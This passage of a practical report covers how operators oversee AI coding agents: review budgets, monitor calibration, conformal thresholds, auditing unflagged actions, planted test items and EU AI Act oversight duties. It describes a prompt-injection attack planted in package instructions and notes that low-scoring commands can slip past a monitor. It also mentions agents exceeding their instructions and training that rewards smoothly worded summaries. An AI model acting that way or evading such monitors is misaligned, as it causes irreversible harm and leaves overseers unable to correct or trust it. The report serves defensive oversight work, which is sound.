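Later review is also limited, because agents produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many had started building tools to monitor the agents.

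Reviewing only the finished product takes much less time than reviewing each action. The Nuro engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes to review in the morning instead of a night's worth of commands. However, a finished change doesn't show everything the agent did along the way, such as whether it read a password file, so an operator who relies on reviewing results still needs a monitor on the agent's actions.

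### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

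Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same rise in interruptions as small. The rate nearly doubles, but experienced users still interrupt the agent in fewer than one turn in ten.

Neither account shows that the interruptions prevent harm. A user might interrupt because the agent has misunderstood the task or is taking too long, and experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. People who persist with a tool for 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up early. Interrupting works only while someone is watching, so it offers little protection to users who run four sessions at once or leave one going overnight.

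### Planted instructions and the remaining misses

Of the dangerous commands auto mode might still allow, Willison worries most about those an attacker has planted. In his example, the instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them is malicious and steals all the data it can reach. The command looks like routine preparation for something the user asked for, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

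Anthropic has some evidence in its favour from a test it commissioned. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's current models in auto mode. Against an OpenAI model with Codex's Auto-review, 5.8% succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version, and the test did not include either company's own browser safeguards.

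The result is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. With all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. In contrast, Auto-review cut the success rate against the OpenAI model from 19% to 5.8%. Even zero successful attacks in 720 attempts can't rule out a true success rate of about 0.4%, and future attackers will adapt. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he believes Anthropic has solved the problem.

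Going back to human approval wouldn't help much with his example, because most people would approve the fetch command too. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. This makes the worst outcome less harmful, so fewer actions need any review. An agent with no access to customer records can't leak them, however badly its reviewer performs. But many useful tasks require that kind of access, and those will still need a monitor.

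### Losing the skill to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues object to the whole trend towards automatic approval. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in.

They also describe how the damage could spread to the agents. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which make later approvals even more careless.

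Mitchell and colleagues reject the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. That view may still be partly right, since there is only limited evidence of lasting skill loss among people who supervise agents. But Mitchell and colleagues' argument doesn't support a return to constant prompts, because they blame repetitive approvals for much of the disengagement.

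Their remedies include having people regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotating reviewers between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when an action goes ahead. Reid and colleagues propose reserving a share of actions or decisions for people. They expect this to keep reviewers engaged and skilled, and to provide training data for the monitor.

Routine decisions reserved for people compete with dangerous ones for attention, as in Turan's model. Having reviewers make the reserved decisions from scratch would give them more practice for the time spent, because clicking "approve" on another harmless request teaches very little. Suppose the invented company's reviewer decides five routine cases a day without seeing the agent's proposal or the monitor's score, at ten minutes each. That takes 50 minutes, or about ten of the day's 96 review slots. Nobody seems to have tested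 whether this is enough practice to preserve a reviewer's skill, so five a day is a guess.

### Does the law require a person to review each action?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the main European rule on human oversight, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get credit. It would therefore cover an agent that rejects job applicants but usually not an ordinary coding agent. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, intervene, and interpret, override or reverse the system's outputs.

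Under the article, oversight should be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An operator could therefore argue that a monitor, a review band and a working stop control satisfy it for low-risk actions. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Since the Act spells out that duty for one kind of system, it is hard to interpret the rest of the article as requiring a person to approve every action.

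As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Operators should check which date now applies to their type of system.

Other laws do require a person for particular decisions, such as denying insurance claims on medical grounds in many American states and deciding users' complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act. An agent's action that amounts to such a decision must go to a person regardless of its risk score. The Cigna case shows that this requirement can achieve little by itself. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about oversight rules in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether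 they realistically can.

Company directors may also have a duty to limit what agents can do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions and do irreversible harm. They conclude that a responsible director couldn't authorise an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. They are promoting a registration system that would provide this, and courts may not accept their whole argument. Even if courts did, the argument requires limits and a way to withdraw permission, but not human approval of every action. They also cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, so a company that stops reviewing its agents' actions should still expect to be held responsible for them.

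## How can an operator check that a threshold is right?

Flagged actions alone can't show whether a threshold is right. Someone has to find out which actions were really dangerous, including some that the monitor let through. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Label a sample of past actions as dangerous or harmless.
2. Calibrate the monitor's scores against those labels.
3. Choose thresholds from the costs of errors and the review budget.
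4. Run the monitor on live traffic without letting it block or escalate anything.
5. Deploy the thresholds, starting with one team or one type of action.
6. Measure the monitor's misses, the reviewers' catch rate and the state of the queue.
7. Adjust the thresholds, and repeat the earlier steps when the agents, the monitor or the work changes.

### Labelling a sample

A simple random sample contains too few dangerous actions to be much use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a stream of work with 20 clear defects per 1,000 items. A random sample of 100 would contain about two, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. At the invented company, a random sample of 1,000 actions would contain only about one dangerous action. Jarmak recommends drawing a fixed number from each group, such as 40 routine, 40 borderline and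 40 defective items. The operator then weights each group by its share of real traffic before estimating any overall rate.

The labellers also have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Turan's three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The cautious reviewer and the one strict about compliance agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47), so they mostly disagreed about how much risk to accept.

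Real people disagree about as much when they have to decide whether an agent may go ahead. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had three computer science students judge 156 proposed actions. For each one, they could let the agent act, have it ask for permission or for a missing fact, or have it refuse. All three agreed on 79 actions, and they split two to one on 70. Even when the user had not asked for the action, 53% of their votes were for letting the agent act, compared with 81% when the user had asked for it.

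Deciding when to interrupt an agent seems to be harder still. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three people mark the actions in a coding agent's 56-action run at which someone should step in. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. This was only one run, and one of the three had to start again after first marking 53 of the 56.

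People agree much more on narrower questions. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), all three raters agreed on whether an agent's action was safe in 70 of 84 cases, after the researchers had dropped some ambiguous scenarios. Pairs of raters in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) agreed on whether the agent had kept within its stated limits in 128 of 160 sessions (80%). For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people sorted 2,264 computer actions into one category for actions that fitted the user's task and three for actions that didn't. Yan also had three people classify 120 tools by what they could do and how sensitive their data was.

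| What people had to judge | Source | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of action a tool can take | Yan | 0.88 |
| Whether an action fitted the user's task | *When Actions Go Off-Task* | 0.84 |
| Whether an action was safe | *AURA-Eval* | 0.76 |
| Whether the agent should act or hold back | Pochampally | 0.54 |
| Whether someone should interrupt at this point | Modgil | 0.05 |

The studies used different statistics and different mixes of cases, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. In Jarmak's example, two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90 of them, but their kappa is only 0.44 because chance would produce 82 agreements.

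Labels may be more consistent if people first record facts, such as what the command does, whether someone can undo it and what the user asked for, and then apply a written policy to those facts. Jarmak describes a team of six who labelled items independently, discussed their disagreements and revised their definitions until their kappa reached 0.88. For cases that remain in dispute, the operator can calculate the miss rate under each reading. If it is 10% under one and 30% under the other, the company needs to settle its policy before it moves the threshold.

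A monitor can often match people's labels without responding to what makes an action dangerous. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that matched the students' majority on 69% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten language models tested. But the rule gave different decisions in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one important feature, such as whether a file is moved to the trash or permanently deleted. An operator can add pairs like these to the labelled sample to check whether a monitor responds to the danger or only to alarming words.

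### Turning scores into probabilities

To build a reliability table, the operator groups labelled actions by the monitor's raw score and calculates what share of each group was dangerous. The figures here are invented.

| Raw score | Actions labelled | Dangerous | Observed share | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | below about 0.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
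| 0.4 to 0.6 | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% |

This monitor's raw scores are far too high to use as probabilities. With the costs assumed earlier, the two thresholds were about 0.07% and 4.2%. An operator who applied them to the raw scores would block an action scoring 0.3, although only one in 250 such actions is dangerous.

The last column shows a simple form of isotonic regression, a correction that replaces each raw score with the observed share of dangerous actions in its group. If a group has a lower share than the group below it, the operator pools the two, because a higher score shouldn't mean a lower risk. Here, pooling gives 20 dangerous actions in 1,000, or 2%, for raw scores from 0.4 to 0.8. After the correction, actions with raw scores between 0.2 and 0.8 go to a person, and the monitor blocks those scoring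 higher.

The lowest group is the hardest to calibrate. Finding no dangerous actions among 1,000 doesn't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which is more than four times the lower threshold. To show that these actions can run without review, people would have to check about 4,500 of them and find nothing dangerous.

Jarmak advises choosing a threshold on one set of labelled actions and reporting its error rates on another. The threshold that does best on a small sample usually does so partly by chance, so its error rates on that sample are lower than they will be in use.

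### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed limit

Conformal methods don't need calibrated probabilities. They use labelled examples to find a cut-off that keeps the rate of some error below a chosen limit. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used one in a system called KnowNo, which decides when a robot should ask a person what to do. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls, one of them metal. The method works like this:

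1. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score.
2. The researchers collect examples (typically 400) in which they know the right step, and record the score that the model gave it.
3. They find the cut-off that the right step's score reaches in, say, 85% of the examples, with a small correction for the limited number of examples.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every step whose score reaches the cut-off.
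5. If exactly one step remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise it asks.

In a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials and asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler method needed help at 72% of steps to plan equally well. The method works even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, a model with badly skewed confidence scores still reached the target, but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. But the guarantee covers only the plan. The robot planned 87% of the kitchen tasks correctly and completed 76%.

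An operator can limit a monitor's miss rate in a similar way. Given n examples of dangerous actions, the lower threshold can be as high as the operator likes, provided that

(examples scoring below the threshold + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ highest acceptable miss rate

Anthropic's test set had 52 real cases. With a limit of 10%, up to four of them can score below the threshold, since 5 ÷ 53 is 9.4%. A limit of 1% would require at least 99 examples, because with 52, even a threshold that missed none would give 1 ÷ 53, or 1.9%.

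This keeps the miss rate under 10% only on average, across all the sets of examples the operator might have drawn. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a stricter version that holds for all but a small, preset share of those sets, but it requires a more cautious threshold and usually more examples. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, at most one of the 52 examples could score below the threshold.

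Operators should check which rate a method limits. *CORA* (2026), which covers agents that operate phone apps, limits how many harmful actions run, as a share of all actions. With a limit of 1%, the invented company could run everything unreviewed, because only 0.1% of its actions are dangerous. Sending every action to reviewers, meanwhile, would meet any limit on misses. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) therefore chooses among the thresholds that meet the limit by weighing the remaining risk against the number of interventions.

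The guarantee depends on future actions resembling the examples, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of dangerous deletions and 40% of data leaks. If 90% of the dangerous examples are deletions and the rest are leaks, its overall miss rate is 8.5%, within a 10% limit. The company then gives its agents an email tool, and leaks grow to half of all dangerous actions. The miss rate rises to 22.5% with the same monitor and threshold. An attacker who writes commands that score low would break the guarantee more directly.

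Dangerous examples usually come from incidents that somebody noticed, so the limit on the monitor's misses may not hold for subtler dangers. The limit also doesn't cover dangerous actions that reviewers approve. Similarly, KnowNo's guarantee holds only if people give the robot correct answers.

### Running the thresholds silently

Before the thresholds take effect, the operator can run them on live traffic and log which actions they would have flagged, as the hospital with the antibiotic alert did. The log shows how many actions would have gone to a person each hour, including in the rush after a software release, and which tools would have produced most of them. Someone can label a sample of the flagged actions to check the precision.

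The first deployment should be small because a silent run can't show what agents do after a block or how well reviewers cope with the queue. Operators who rely on agents to ask for permission should also test them on real tasks. All the models in Pochampally's study stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a described action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

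### Looking for misses among the unflagged actions

Once the thresholds are live, reviewers see only what the monitor escalates. They can measure its precision from their queue, but the dangerous actions it missed never appear there. With the two-stage classifier, the invented company's 9,952 unflagged actions a day include about 1.7 dangerous ones. Someone checking unflagged actions at random would need to check about 17,500 to expect to find three dangerous ones, which would take 182 eight-hour days at five minutes per check.

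Checking more of the actions that came close to a flag makes the search more productive. In the table, which covers 30 days at the company, auditors check one in ten of the actions that the quick filter flagged and the slower stage cleared, and one in 100 of those the filter passed.

| Group | Actions | Checks | Dangerous actions the auditors can expect to find | Each one found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
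| Flagged by the filter, then cleared | 24,300 | 2,430 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Passed by the filter | 274,260 | 2,743 | 0.2 | 100 |

The last column corrects for the uneven sampling. If the auditors find three dangerous actions in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 3 × 10 + 0 × 100 = 30 misses in 30 days, or one a day. The same 5,173 checks spread evenly over all unflagged actions would find only 0.9 of those 30 misses on average. Either way, the checks would take one person about 11 weeks.

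The estimate of total misses is still rough, because finding no dangerous actions in 2,743 checks of the larger group is compatible with as many as ten a day there. The standard error of the daily total is 1.6, only slightly lower than the figure of about 1.8 with even sampling. Extra checks near the threshold are more useful for deciding whether to move it, since a small change would send those actions to a reviewer.

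A second model could reread the larger group and pick out actions for people to check. But Jarmak warns that auditing only the actions on which automated checkers disagree misses the mistakes they share, so some actions should still be chosen at random.

Labelling errors can also outnumber the real misses. If auditors wrongly call 1% of harmless actions dangerous, 17,500 checks will produce about 175 false misses along with the three real ones. A second person should confirm every apparent miss before it counts.

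### Testing reviewers with planted items

An operator can measure the catch rate by putting known dangerous actions in the review queue and making sure they never run, even if a reviewer approves them. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying near misses from the company's history. People first judge these cases with plenty of time, and the operator then compares their answers with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

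Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the live scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat and learn at once whether it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of these images must retrain.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million projected-threat tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose score on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than for projected threats. Projected threats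 were therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find.

The projected threats may have been too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged 34% unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 8% of the images with a threat inside a bag unrealistic, compared with 65% of those with a threat among loose items in a tray.

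An operator can make test items harder to recognise by changing one detail of a real action, such as the address that receives a file. Reviewers would easily recognise a command to wipe a database as a test if it were planted in a session about fixing a spelling mistake.

#### What 50 test items can tell an operator

Suppose the invented company's reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted items, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 79% to 96%. With the costs assumed earlier, the lower threshold stays between 0.06% and 0.08% across that range, but the upper one could be anywhere from 2% to 9%. Fifty items are therefore enough to set the lower threshold but not the upper one. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take around 140 items.

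Judging individual reviewers takes more tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per airport screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 when the result affects someone's job, which took an average of 214 tests per screener. Telling screeners apart took more tests as their detection rates approached 90%.

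#### The costs of planted items

The company's reviewer would need about ten minutes a day to check two planted items, and would have 50 results after 25 working days. Adding the two items to the queue of 48 escalations, eight of them dangerous, changes the mix only slightly.

The distortion is much larger when danger is rare. Suppose reviewers get the 810 actions a day that the classifier's two stages disagree about, and one of them is dangerous. Planting eight test items a day would make dangerous actions about nine times as common. This may keep reviewers more alert, which is one reason airports plant test items, but the measured catch rate applies only while the testing continues.

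Reviewers may also learn to spot the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could start looking for faults in the test images instead of threats. Familiarity with the images may also have raised scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. They add that a screener who learns that a suspicious image was not a test may wrongly assume the bag is safe. They therefore recommend keeping covert tests as well. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a security team staging a whole dangerous session without warning the reviewers.

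Some planted items should be harmless, so that the test also measures wrongful refusals.

### What to watch after deployment

Reid and colleagues list several measures to track in a review queue, including those in the table.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age (how long items have been waiting) | Reviewers are falling behind | Whether their decisions are right, since approving everything unread also keeps the queue short |
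| Time per decision | Some decisions were too quick for anyone to have read the request | Whether a slower reviewer understood it |
| Approval rate | Something has changed in the agents, the monitor or the reviewers | How many dangerous actions reviewers catch |
| Seeded catch rate | How often reviewers stop dangers like the planted ones | How they handle unfamiliar dangers, or what the monitor misses |

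One recommendation is to set a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Small changes in these measures are often noise. If flags arrive independently, a company that averages 48 a day should expect daily counts from about 34 to 62. A drop from 45 of 50 planted items caught one month to 40 of 50 the next could also easily be chance.

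The following events are good reasons to recalibrate:

- a new version of the model behind the agent or the monitor, or a change to the monitor's prompt
- new tools, permissions or kinds of work for the agents
- a change in the company's policy on what counts as dangerous
- new reviewers, or a clear fall in the seeded catch rate
- a lasting change in the number of flags or the spread of scores
- a serious dangerous action that got through

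Even a minor change to a prompt can alter how often a model chooses to act. Pochampally put the same 48 questions to ten models in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which the model chose to act shifted by as much as 52.5 percentage points for one model and by only 4.2 for another. A monitor built on a language model may be just as sensitive to wording. Jarmak recommends storing the monitor's version and threshold with every labelled sample, because otherwise an unannounced update to the model makes it impossible to tell why the error rates changed.

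A single incident doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, since a company that expects 1.7 misses a day will sometimes have a serious one. The operator should look at the missed action's score. If the score was just below the threshold, and the operator checks similar actions and finds more dangerous ones than expected, lowering the threshold makes sense. If the score was close to zero, a threshold low enough to catch the action would send thousands of harmless actions to the reviewer. In that case, the right remedy is a fixed rule for that kind of action or a better monitor.
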